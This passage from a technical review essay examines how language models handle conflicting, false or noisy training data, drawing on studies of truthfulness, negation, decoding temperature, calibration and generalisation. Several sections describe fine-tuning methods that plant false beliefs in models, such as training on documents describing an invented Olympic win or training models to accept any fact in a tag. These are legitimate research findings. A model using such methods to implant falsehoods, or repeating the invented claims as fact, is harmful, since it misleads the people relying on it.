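A model can recognise a source by its other claims as well as by its style or name. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2024) explains truthful answers in terms of personas, which are types of writer that a model learns to recognise. Some of these types write mostly true things. If a context looks like the work of a truthful type, the model raises the probability of true continuations, even on subjects where it has not seen that writer before.

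In that account, true and false statements also differ in their wording, so a model could identify the persona from vocabulary. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network could learn to distinguish true from false statements without any difference in wording. They trained a one-layer transformer on four-token sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Both attributes were correct in most sequences and random in the rest.

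Suppose 99% of sequences are correct and there are 512 possible attributes. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first pair always assigns the correct second attribute a probability of about 99%. A model that checks the first pair can assign it nearly 100% after a correct pair and spread its probability evenly over all 512 attributes after a wrong one. With many attributes, checking the first pair lowers the average loss by the entropy of a 99/1 split, which is 0.056 nats. The largest possible reduction is 0.693 nats, at a 50/50 split.

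The one-layer network detects errors by comparing the attribute it has just read with the one it has memorised for the first subject. It adds the memorised attribute's pattern and subtracts the pattern of the attribute it has just read. If the two attributes are the same, their patterns partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. Normalisation then divides by the vector's length, so the remaining scores are larger and the prediction is sharper than after a wrong pair, where this cancellation doesn't happen.

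In a version with all parameters trained, the network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. A simple linear classifier could separate correct from wrong sequences in the network's internal representations only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the network stopped giving high probability to the memorised attribute after a wrong first pair. Small transformers trained on pairs of ordinary factual sentences went through the same two phases.

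In this work, the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that appears with it most often in the training data. In the original Ostley corpus, that is 1847, as given in the guidebook. The mechanism could favour a less common but correct claim only if that claim tended to appear alongside others that the network had already learned as true.

It is uncertain whether false claims cluster enough in natural text. Ravfogel and colleagues used a corpus of 2,913 news articles with labels for the factuality of each event. About 2.1% of the events were labeled "certainly false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened. In "The troops did not cross the border", the crossing would be labeled certainly false, though the article may be accurate. The figures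 therefore show that denials cluster, which is weak evidence that errors do.

A test on Llama 3 8B fits the hypothesis better. The correct last word of a factual statement was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Imitating the pattern in the prompt could produce the same drop. However, shifting the model's internal representations in the direction that separates true from false sentences tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences. So the model's representation of truth seems to affect its predictions, although the shift might also act in other ways.

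### Statements marked as false

A warning is the most explicit cue that a claim is false. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that described an invented event in detail, with warnings before and after the text that none of it was true. They trained a separate model on each of six claims, one of which was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They then asked 50 questions per claim in several formats and measured the belief rate, which is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

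For Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, the average belief rate rose from 2.5% to 88.6% after training on the documents with warnings. Training on the same documents without the warnings raised it to 92.4%, so the warnings made little difference. Repeating a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help. Labels that called the text fiction or gave the claim a 3% chance of being true didn't help either, and a smaller Qwen model trained with them had a belief rate above 97%.

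The models could understand the warnings. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training the models on them, the belief rate was 15.3%. *How language models process negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found working mechanisms for negation in two other models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some components suppress the idea that the text negates. More often, the network builds a representation of the whole negative phrase, so that "not gas" raises the probability of liquids and solids.

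The belief rate depended heavily on the wording of the training documents. It was 39.9% with an added correction that named the real winner. When the negation was inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", it was 0% for one claim and 7% for another. This makes sense in terms of the loss. The model has to predict a denial after "Ed Sheeran did not", but after a paragraph of warnings it has to predict a detailed account of Sheeran winning, and learning that account lowers the loss whether or not it is true.

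So Negation Neglect does not contradict frequency matching. In these documents, the account does follow the warnings. A later question in a chat is a different context, for which the documents provide no frequencies. Mayne and colleagues have good evidence that the loss doesn't determine the answer in a chat. They trained a model on the documents along with 150 questions whose answers did not endorse the claim (for example, the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015). The model learned to deny the claim in chats, and its loss on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12. A model trained without those questions reached the same loss but affirmed the claim.

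When Mayne and colleagues then removed the questions and trained on the documents alone, the model soon went back to affirming the claim. Since the two solutions fit the documents equally well, something other than the loss on the documents must favour one of them. They call it an inductive bias towards treating claims as true, but do not establish where it comes from. In another short test, they put a description of the claim in the user's message and did not train the model to predict that description. The model then learned to write the documents without coming to affirm the claim. Presumably it could copy the details from the message and did not need to store them.

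These results come from intensive fine-tuning on one claim at a time. In pretraining, other documents usually identify a well-known novel as fiction or a hoax as a hoax, which may be why models don't generally mistake novels for history. But the work on source reliability and personas suggests that models learn during pretraining to discount unreliable documents. If they do, that ability was too weak or too narrow to help here, as Mayne and colleagues also conclude.

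### Conflicting evidence in the prompt

A model can also fail to use a cue in its context. Xun (2026) studied this in *Evidence-Type Competition* using Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the data is the opposite of the real effect. For example, if the sickest patients take the most medicine, records may show that people who take more recover less often, even though the medicine helps. An experiment that sets the dose would show the benefit.

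Xun trained small transformers on numerical records from simulated systems with such hidden causes. Some records were observations. Others came from experiments that set one variable, and their format marked them as experimental. The models had to predict how a variable *Y* would respond if someone set a variable *X* to various values. In all 50 test systems, raising *X* caused *Y* to rise, but in the observations *Y* tended to fall as *X* rose.

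A model trained and tested with observations alone predicted the wrong direction in 29 of the 50 systems. A model trained and tested with a mixture of observations and experiments was wrong in 19, and one with experiments alone was wrong in four, about as many as sampling noise would produce. These models were trained separately, so comparing them cannot show how the prompt affects a single model. To test that, Xun took the model trained on mixtures, kept four experimental records in the prompt and varied the rest.

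| Prompt for the same trained model | Systems compared | Right direction | Nearly flat | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One observation added | 37 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| Two observations added | 37 | 22 | 12 | 3 |
| Four observations added | 37 | 17 | 9 | 11 |
| Four observations added | 33 | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| The same four with all values set to zero | 33 | 25 | 7 | 1 |

Adding the observations reversed the predicted direction in a substantial minority of systems, even though the parameters and the wording of the question stayed the same. The last two rows show that the values in the observations mattered more than their presence or format.

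The format of the records showed which were experimental, and the experimental records gave the correct answer. Xun attributes the failure to the training data. Hidden causes affected only a small share of the variable pairs, so the trend in the observations gave the right answer to most training questions. A network can easily lower its average loss by following that trend, and once it has learned to do so, treating the exceptions separately reduces the loss only a little more.

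The evidence is weaker for the claim that the model could use the experiments all along and that the observations merely stopped it from doing so. In the original training data, *X* always had a positive effect, so a model could get the direction right by default. Xun retrained the models on systems with effects in both directions. The model trained only on experiments still learned to predict the effect, with slopes averaging 74% of the true size, but the model trained on mixtures did not, and its average slope was close to zero. Some of the apparent recovery when the observations disappear may therefore be a return to predicting a positive effect by default.

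The study is a preprint by a single author at a company, and its main models have only 26 million parameters. At 930 million parameters, the mixture model still predicted the wrong direction in 14 of 44 systems, compared with 3 of 50 for the model that saw only experiments. All the data were simulated numbers, so it is unclear how often this happens with ordinary text.

### When a cue separates the claims

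A cue can separate conflicting claims only if it comes before them and predicts which one follows. The Ostley headings do both, and using them lowers the loss by about half a nat per sentence. If only one sentence in a hundred had a heading, the average reduction would be 0.005 nats, and learning what the headings mean would help the network much less. The reduction is also smaller if an easier cue gives the right answer most of the time, as the observations did in Xun's simulations.

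The warnings in the Negation Neglect experiments don't meet this requirement. In each run, every document contained the same false claim and the warnings, so the warnings couldn't help the model decide between that claim and another. A fairer test of whether models can learn such a marker would include many claims, some with warnings and some without, and other text that shows which claims are true. Mayne and colleagues tried a small version of this, with mixed or negative results.

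Training on many facts has worked better for a different kind of marker. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents about many false facts, with each fact in a tag at the start of its document. The goal was for the model to accept any new fact in such a tag. The belief rate kept rising with more training facts, although on some tests it stayed below that of models trained on each fact separately. The tag states the fact that the document describes, so using the tag lowers the loss on every document.

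A network may also learn a cue that has nothing to do with reliability. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* reports that models associate sentence structures with the topics they usually accompany in training, and sometimes follow this association instead of the prompt's meaning. A model trained on a corpus where guidebooks mostly use short sentences could therefore give the guidebooks' year after any short sentence about Ostley, including one from a county history.

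## From learned probabilities to stated answers

A model that matches the frequencies in its data can still give answers that are much more or much less accurate than the data. Suppose a corpus gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and a model learns the answer frequencies exactly. A program that samples from the model's probabilities is right 40% of the time. With greedy decoding, the program is always right if twelve wrong answers share the other 60% evenly, at 5% each, but always wrong if a single wrong answer has all 60%.

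Greedy decoding therefore gives the right answer whenever that answer is more probable than any single wrong one, even if its probability is below half. Careless slips in arithmetic lead to many different results, so greedy decoding removes most of them. But everyone who applies the same false rule gets the same wrong result, and if they outnumber the people who get the answer right, greedy decoding repeats their error every time. On the Ostley corpus, where the date is wrong in 70% of sentences, greedy decoding gives the wrong date in every answer.

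### Temperature

Between sampling and greedy decoding there is a continuous range, set by the temperature *T* that divides the scores before softmax. A score is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant, so dividing the scores by *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T*:

*q*ᵢ(*T*) = *q*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σ *q*ⱼ^(1/*T*).

At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as *T* approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. At *T* = 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling. The right answer's 0.4 becomes 0.16, and each of the twelve wrong answers goes from 0.05 to 0.0025, for a total of 0.03. The right answer then has a probability of 0.16/0.19, or 84%. If a single wrong answer had the whole 60% instead, its square would be 0.36, and the right answer's probability would fall to 0.16/0.52, or 31%.

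| Temperature | Right answer, against twelve wrong ones at 5% each | Right answer, against one wrong one at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 45% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

These figures assume that each answer is one token. They can change when answers have several tokens, because programs apply the temperature to each token, not to whole answers. Suppose the right year is 1902, the twelve wrong years are all in the 1800s, and the model writes a year as two tokens. The first token has a 60% probability of being "18" and a 40% probability of being "19". Greedy decoding picks "18" and so cannot produce 1902, although 1902 is the most probable complete answer. At a temperature of 0.5, the right year has a probability of 31%, compared with 84% if each year were one token. Sampling many complete answers at a temperature of 1 and taking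 the most frequent one avoids the problem.

### Chess models that outplay their training data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word for cases where a model outperforms everyone who produced its data. They first prove that a model can't do this by matching frequencies and sampling from them, if all the people contribute equally to every situation. The model's probabilities are then the average of theirs, so its expected reward is also the average of theirs, which can't exceed the highest.

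Lowering the temperature removes this limit. In one example, each player knows the best move in a different part of the game and moves at random elsewhere. With ten such players and twenty possible moves, the best move has a probability of 14.5% in the combined data and every other move has 4.5%. Greedy decoding finds the best move every time, even though each player knows the best move in only a tenth of the game.

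To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, an online chess server. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The training data gave each game as text, without ratings, a board or the rules. Each model then played 100 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at each of three levels, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

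The models capped at 1000 and 1300 exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and both reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. The improvement was small in most positions and large in a few, as we would expect if low temperature mainly prevents occasional blunders.

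The model capped at 1500 did not exceed that rating at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, since a majority vote helps only if players make different mistakes. In common positions, stronger groups' moves did vary less. But this measure also counts variety among good moves, and three models are too few to rule out other explanations. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached about the same rating, so 1500 may be close to the best that a network of this size can do without the board position as input.

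Low temperature also improved several ordinary language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as the removal of errors and do not claim that it lets a model find solutions no expert could.

### Independent errors and shared ones

Chess data gives researchers little control over who makes which mistake, so Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used invented facts and simulated sources in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. Each source was right about a fixed share of the facts. About the rest, it held a wrong belief of the right type, such as the wrong country. The researchers drew these errors separately for each source, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs that stated the sources' beliefs.

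With 100 sources that were each right about 20% of the facts, greedy decoding answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. At a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed close to that of a single source. The number of sources matters because, with only five, there is a 33% chance that none is right about a given fact. With 100, about 20 give the right answer, while the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones.

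People who don't know a subject often share the same misconception, and then a vote makes things worse. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can still do well if people write more about what they know. Suppose ten local historians know when settlers founded Ostley, and each has a 90% chance of writing about it. Ninety other people believe the wrong year given in a guidebook, and each has a 5% chance of writing about it. On average, the corpus contains 9 correct sentences and 4.5 wrong ones, so a model that matches these frequencies gives the right year a probability of 67%, although only 10% of the people know it. With greedy decoding, the model gives the right year every time.

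In a second experiment, sources knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but were more likely to write about subjects they knew. Accuracy was nearly perfect with enough sources, and it increased as sources kept more closely to their own subjects. This supports the claim about specialisation. However, the experiment still drew each source's errors separately, so it did not test the harder case where all the non-experts repeat the same falsehood.

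### Human learners

Psychologists have long studied whether people match frequencies or choose the most common option. In a typical experiment, a person guesses which of two lights will flash next, and light A flashes at random 70% of the time. Adults soon guess A on about 70% of trials. That makes them right 58% of the time, compared with 70% if they always guessed A.

Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, looked for the same behaviour in language learning. They taught adults an artificial language of 51 words in which a determiner (a word like "the") followed the noun in 45%, 60%, 75% or 100% of noun phrases, depending on the version. In the first three versions, nothing in the sentence predicted when a determiner would appear. After six sessions of just under half an hour each, the adults used determiners about as often as they had heard them. In a second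 experiment with a similar language, many children aged five to seven spoke a more regular language than the one they had heard.

Adults can also regularise when there are many alternatives. In *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (Hudson Kam and Newport, 2009), learners heard the main determiner in 60% of noun phrases. In the other 40%, some heard no determiner, while others heard one of 2, 4, 8 or 16 alternatives. With 16 alternatives, each occurred in only 2.5% of noun phrases. Adults reproduced the variation when there were few alternatives, but used the main form almost all the time when there were very many. They learned rare determiners accurately when these occurred in consistent contexts, so rarity alone didn't cause the regularisation. Children almost always regularised.

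Cross-entropy is lowest when a model gives the main form a probability of 60%, however many alternatives share the rest. The transformers that Zucchet and colleagues trained missed their targets mostly by spreading probability too widely, whereas adults did the opposite when there were many alternatives.

Regularising makes a language more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. Hudson Kam and Newport describe a deaf child, known as Simon, who learned American Sign Language only from his parents. His parents had learned it late and used it inconsistently. For vehicles, they mostly used a handshape that is not typical of the language, and Simon used that handshape consistently.

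It is unclear why children regularise more. A common explanation is their limited memory, but *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* argues that this is unlikely to be the main cause, because other experiments found that memory limits do not always lead to more regularisation. *With or Without a System* cites evidence that preferences also matter, because people are more likely to regularise a majority word order they already prefer.

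### A similar task in a prompt

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, a text version of an experiment that Schuler and co-authors ran with people in 2016. The artificial language had nine nouns. In one version, five took the regular plural ending *-ka* and four had exceptional endings. In the other, three were regular and six were exceptions. The regular nouns were more frequent, so *-ka* appeared in most plurals in both versions. Learners then had to pluralize six new nouns.

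| Share of plurals with *-ka* | Five regular nouns | Three regular nouns |
|---|---|---|
| In the language they learned from | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Adults, new nouns | 65% | 51.7% |
| Children, new nouns | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini, new nouns | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o, new nouns | 41.7% | 5.0% |

Ma and Xu conclude that o3-mini matches probabilities as adults do, while GPT-4o responds more to how many nouns are regular. But the averages combine very different results. Some adults used *-ka* for every new noun and others used it rarely or never, and the runs of o3-mini split in a similar way. An average of 57% can therefore come from mixing runs that almost always use *-ka* with runs that almost never do, even if there is little probability matching within any run.

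The settings also make the GPT-4o result hard to interpret. The researchers ran the model at a temperature of 0, which hides how it divides probability between endings. The 15 runs in each condition used only three different orders of the text, so they can't be treated as 15 independent learners.

More importantly, prompting doesn't change a model's parameters. When a model trains on the artificial language, each plural adjusts its scores until, ideally, they match the frequencies. In a prompt, all the plurals are part of one context, which the model continues using what it learned about such texts in earlier training. Cross-entropy training could lead a model to copy the frequencies in a prompt, look for a rule, or treat the most common ending as the right one, depending on which best predicted similar texts. GPT-4o and o3-mini had also gone through later training with other goals, and o3-mini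 was trained to reason before answering. The experiment provides evidence about how these two models use examples, but almost none about what a model learns from conflicting sentences in its training data.

### What later training changes

Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning still uses cross-entropy, but on a much smaller set of chosen replies, so it trains the model to match the frequencies in those replies. Preference training and reinforcement learning instead raise the probability of replies that score highly with people or automatic checks.

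A pure reward would push all the probability onto the best answer, so developers often add a penalty, *β* times the KL divergence from the model they started with. If *p* is that model's probability for an answer and *r* is the reward, the optimum is

*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ exp(*r*ᵢ/*β*) / Σ *p*ⱼ exp(*r*ⱼ/*β*).

Suppose the starting model gives 1847 and 1852 probabilities of 70% and 30%, and *β* is 0.5. If 1852 gets a reward of 1 and 1847 gets 0, the optimal probabilities are 24% for 1847 and 76% for 1852. If the raters trust the guidebook and reward 1847 instead, the split is about 95/5. If they reward both years equally, it stays at 70/30. Rewards can sharpen the distribution even if nobody checks the facts. If raters prefer familiar answers, so that the reward is *β* ln *p*, the optimum is proportional to *p*². This is the same as sampling from the starting model at temperature 0.5, and gives 84/16.

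West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four versions of it that had been trained further, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. When they asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the base model's answers were fairly evenly spread. The other versions gave 7 much more often than any other number, and Llama-Instruct, Meta's chat version, gave it most of the time. When they asked for ten random integers in a row, the base model repeated numbers about as often as a random process would, while the most common result for each of the other versions was no repeats.

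The models also played games against an opponent that could see the probabilities of their next moves. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent played the move that beat the model's most likely move. In hide-and-seek, it searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
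|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only (Tulu) | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Preference training (Tulu) | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Full Tulu recipe, with reinforcement learning | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in every column, and the version with only supervised fine-tuning came second in three of the four. That order is plausible, since supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss and changes only the data. West and Potts raised the temperature until each 8-billion-parameter chat version had at least as much entropy as the base model, but the chat versions' random integers were still less uniform than the base model's, apparently because much of the extra probability went to text that was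 not a valid number.

This is good evidence that later training concentrates probability, but it doesn't measure the distance from corpus frequencies. People asked for a random number also favour 7, so a model that matched human text exactly might be less uniform than these base models. The base model's most common answer was also 7, which fits the argument by Fortier, Chen and West that later training mainly brings out preferences already present. Cao and colleagues found that loss on human text rose after such training, which is more direct evidence of a move away from corpus frequencies.

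### Chat answers as evidence about pretraining

If a chat model always answers 1847, its base model may still have matched the corpus's 70/30 split, and greedy decoding or later training may have made the answer consistent. If the chat model always answers 1852, the base model may have inferred the true year from other text, or it may have favoured 1847 until raters corrected it. Setting the temperature to 1 or reading the chat model's token probabilities removes the effect of decoding, but not the effect of later training.

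To find out what a model learned from cross-entropy training, researchers need to test the base model, and should give it the beginning of a sentence from the corpus instead of a chat question. They can then repeat the measurement after each later stage of training to see which stage changed the answer.

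## Whether frequencies carry over to inputs never seen

If a context never occurs in the corpus, its conditional frequencies are undefined. It also adds nothing to the training loss, so minimising the loss doesn't require any particular probabilities after it. The model's predictions there depend on how it generalises from other text.

We can still ask whether the model reproduces the frequencies of similar contexts. Suppose a corpus has thousands of short entries, each about a different town. Each entry gives the years of the town's charter and its oldest church, then a founding year. The founding year matches the charter's in 70% of entries and the church's in the other 30%. We then give the model the start of an entry about a new town.

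A model could carry over the 70/30 split to new towns in two ways. It could give the charter's year a probability of 70% for every town, or it could give a probability near 100% to the charter's year for 70% of the towns and to the church's year for the rest. Sampled answers would have the same overall shares in both cases. With greedy decoding, the first model would always write the charter's year, while the second would write the church's year for 30% of the towns.

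### Mislabelled animals

The second pattern appears in image classifiers, as Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found in *Distributional Generalization*. They relabeled 30% of the dogs as cats in the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained a network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. On new photographs, the network labeled roughly 30% of the dogs as cats and labeled the other classes normally.

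In another experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal used only the labels "animal" and "object", and labelled 30% of the cats as objects, which made about 3% of all labels wrong. The trained network called roughly 30% of new cats objects and made few such mistakes with other animals. It must have learned to tell cats from other animals, even though no label identified them.

This is surprising because the classifier outputs only its top label, as in greedy decoding. Since 70% of the cats have the label "animal", a network that had learned the 70/30 split would call every cat an animal, which is also the most accurate policy. Instead, the labels look like random draws at the training frequencies, although the network always gives the same photograph the same label. Nakkiran and Bansal examined only the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much probability the network put on each one.

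They call this behaviour distributional generalisation. Ordinary generalisation means that a network's error rate is about the same on training data and new data. Distributional generalisation means that many other averages are also about the same, such as the share of cats that the network calls objects. A network that fits every training label outputs exactly those labels on the training set, so its outputs on new inputs should be distributed like them.

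Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that label frequencies carry over to unseen inputs within any group that the same kind of classifier could learn to recognise from the same amount of data. Cats are one such group. If the wrong labels had instead been given to photographs taken on a Tuesday, the network could not have recognised the group, and we would expect its errors to spread over all photographs.

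They also conjecture that two networks trained separately on data from the same source agree about as often as either one matches the labels of new data. We would expect this if each output were a random draw. For cats, two independent draws agree with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, and a draw matches a new label with the same probability. Two networks that always output the more common label would agree every time but match only 70% of the labels.

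Nakkiran and Bansal prove their conjectures for one simple method, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. The training photograph most similar to a new cat is usually another cat, and 30% of the training cats are labelled "object", so the classifier gives about 30% of new cats that label. Nakkiran and Bansal suspect that neural networks also generalise locally in some sense, and found similar behaviour in decision trees and kernel methods.

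In pretraining, a language model usually trains on most of its text only once or a few times, and it does not fit every token. Its expected loss on new town entries is lowest when it predicts 70/30 for each town. We therefore expect the first pattern after pretraining, and perhaps something closer to the second after many passes over a small fine-tuning set.

### Tempered overfitting

Later theoretical work examines how well a network does on new data when it fits every wrong label in its training set. The overfitting is called benign if the network's error is still close to the lowest possible, catastrophic if the network does no better than a trivial guess, and tempered if the result is in between. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves that overfitting is tempered for deep networks with binary weights, both when the network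 is the smallest that fits the training data and when it is picked at random from all those that fit.

Suppose each label is wrong with probability ε, independently of the input. Harel and colleagues show that the chosen network disagrees with the noisy labels of new data with a probability of about 2ε(1 − ε). To see what this means, let *e* be the network's error rate against the true labels. The network disagrees with a noisy label when exactly one of the two is wrong, which has a probability of

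*e*(1 − ε) + (1 − *e*)ε.

This equals 2ε(1 − ε) when *e* = ε. The network is therefore wrong about new inputs roughly as often as the training labels were. With 30% noise, it disagrees with 42% of new labels, compared with 30% for the best possible predictor and 50% for a coin toss. The random draws described above give the same 42%.

If the errors depend on the input, the proof gives only an upper bound on disagreement, which is about 46% at 30% noise. A counting argument roughly explains this number. Recording which of *N* labels are wrong takes about 0.88 bits per label at this noise level, and Harel and colleagues show that a network can memorise the errors with hardly more weights than that requires. The smallest network that fits the data is therefore one of only about 2^(0.88*N*) candidates. A candidate that disagrees with half of all noisy labels would fit *N* of them by chance with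 probability 2^(−*N*). The expected number of such candidates that fit is therefore 2^(−0.12*N*), which is close to zero for large *N*. The same calculation rules out any candidate that disagrees with more than 46% of noisy labels.

The proof doesn't involve images or gradient descent, so the carry-over of error rates is not specific to either. It assumes that inputs almost never repeat, which is also true of long contexts in text. However, the result for independent noise concerns the average error when all inputs are equally likely to be mislabeled, so it doesn't explain why the errors in the image experiments were confined to cats.

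### Calibration over meanings

For language models, the best evidence of this kind comes from questions with known answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each question at a temperature of 1. Because the same answer can have many wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", they used another language model to reduce each one to a short form. They took the model's confidence to be the share of samples with the most common meaning. The model is calibrated over meanings if, for example, its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

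Base models did very well on this test when they answered in a single word or a full sentence. The experiments used four question datasets and models from several families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

The explanation extends the argument by Błasiok and colleagues that a model is calibrated when no simple adjustment to its output would reduce its loss. Here the adjustment applies to meanings. For example, if a model is 70% confident in its answers to a set of questions but only 60% of them are right, it could reduce its loss by scaling down the probability of every wording of its most likely answer and scaling up all other answers. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce its loss. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement the network can easily learn.

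The adjustment is difficult because a model writes one token at a time. To make answers that mean Paris less probable, it has to lower the probability of "Paris" as the first token and change what it writes after "It's". The network therefore needs an estimate, at the first token, of how likely its finished answer is to mean Paris. This estimate does not require information about whether Paris is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the network can make this estimate at every point in the answer, a small additional computation is enough for the adjustment. They have only partial theoretical support for the claim that training finds the adjustment.

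This account predicts that calibration should fail when a model reasons step by step before answering, because the model usually can't predict its answer before it reasons. It also gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which changes the objective. In the experiments, base models were reliably calibrated only when they answered directly, and instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any of the three answer styles.

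Many of these questions probably never appear word for word in the training text, so the result is good evidence that probabilities remain meaningful in new contexts. But it concerns only averages over many questions. The test also compares the model with correct answers rather than with what people wrote, and these can differ where an error is common.

### New combinations of known facts

Some frequencies in the training data are due to chance, and a model that learned only those would be of little use on new inputs. Zhang and Chen (2026) calculated how much a model can reduce its loss by learning these chance frequencies, and tested whether learning them makes it worse at combining facts, in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*.

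The experiment used an invented world of 1,000 entities in two separate groups, A and B. Simple sentences state one fact, such as "Ann's mother is Beth", and combined sentences link two, such as "Ann's mother's birthplace is Corley". To complete that combined sentence without having seen it in training, a model has to recall that Ann's mother is Beth and then where Beth was born. The training set contained all 10,000 simple facts about both groups and 10,000 of the 50,000 possible combined sentences about group A. The test used combined sentences about group B, whose members never appeared in a combined sentence in training.

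These sentences have conflicting continuations. After "Ann's mother's", any of ten relations could follow, such as "birthplace" or "employer". In the training set, only about two of the ten follow any given opening, and chance determines which. A model that treats all entities alike would give each relation 10%. If two relations follow an opening once each, a model that has memorised this gives each of them 50%, and its loss is lower by ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 nats.

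Zhang and Chen split the training loss into three parts:

loss = *H* + *R* + Δ.

*H* is the entropy of the training frequencies. *R* is the KL divergence between those frequencies and the predictions of the best model that treats all entities alike. Δ is the actual model's loss minus the loss of this reference model. Only Δ depends on the actual model, and it equals −*R* when the model matches every training frequency. *R* is therefore the amount by which a model lowers its loss when it reproduces the training frequencies instead of following the general pattern.

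In this training set, *R* was 2.03 nats per combined sentence. The choice of the second relation accounted for 1.37 of that. Another 0.35 arose because combined sentences never mention group B. For every member of group B, the training text continues an opening like "Ann's mother" with "is", and never with the "'s" that begins a combined question. A model that matched the training frequencies exactly would therefore give every test question a probability of zero. The test supplies the question and measures only the model's answer.

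An ordinary eight-layer transformer answered at most 1.2% of the test questions correctly, whether it learned to predict every token or only the answers. Zhang and Chen therefore designed Baton, a network that runs the same layers twice. Between runs, it passes on the intermediate entity (Beth, in the example) in the form a word in the text would have. The best version of Baton got 99% of the test questions right at the end of training when it learned to predict only the answers. When it learned to predict every token, its accuracy rose to 78% on average and then fell to 49%.

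To see whether the training frequencies caused the fall, they changed the targets at the three positions where the next token is open.

| Targets at the open positions | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at the end | Range at the end, six runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that came next (ordinary training) | 78% | 49% | 14–86% |
| Training frequencies | 93% | 73% | 41–95% |
| Predictions of the reference model | 93% | 58% | 21–82% |
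| The same, with no target for the second relation | 100% | 99% | 99–100% |
| None (answers only) | 99% | 99% | 96–100% |

Using the training frequencies as targets, which only removes the noise from seeing one token at a time, raised final accuracy from 49% to 73%. Using the reference model's predictions also removes any reward for learning chance patterns in the sample, but final accuracy was still only 58%. The incentive to match the training frequencies therefore does not explain why accuracy stays below that of answer-only training. Doubling the number of combined sentences supports this conclusion, because it reduced *R* to 1.24 nats, but average final accuracy over the same four runs fell from 52% to 29%.

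With the reference targets, the harm came only from predicting the second relation. Predicting "birthplace" after "Ann's mother's" disrupted the later step from Beth to her birthplace, although the network still answered simple questions about both facts. Zhang and Chen could not explain how. With ordinary targets, dropping this prediction helped less, and the final accuracy was 61%.

These results come from a network with 3.4 million parameters, trained on one sentence pattern with 3,000 passes over the same 20,000 sentences. With a different way of encoding word positions, even training on answers alone ended at 82%. The experiment shows that a network can lose the ability to combine facts while learning to predict every token, but it is weak evidence about whether this happens in the pretraining of large models.

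### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

A small share of wrong answers in fine-tuning data can make a model much less accurate. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,373 problems from GSM8K, a collection of primary-school maths problems with worked solutions. One version of the data replaced the solutions to 10% of the problems with a bare answer that was off by one or two, such as "The answer is 73". On new problems, with greedy decoding, the model trained on the original data was right 74.0% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the model trained on the partly wrong data. Training for longer didn't help.

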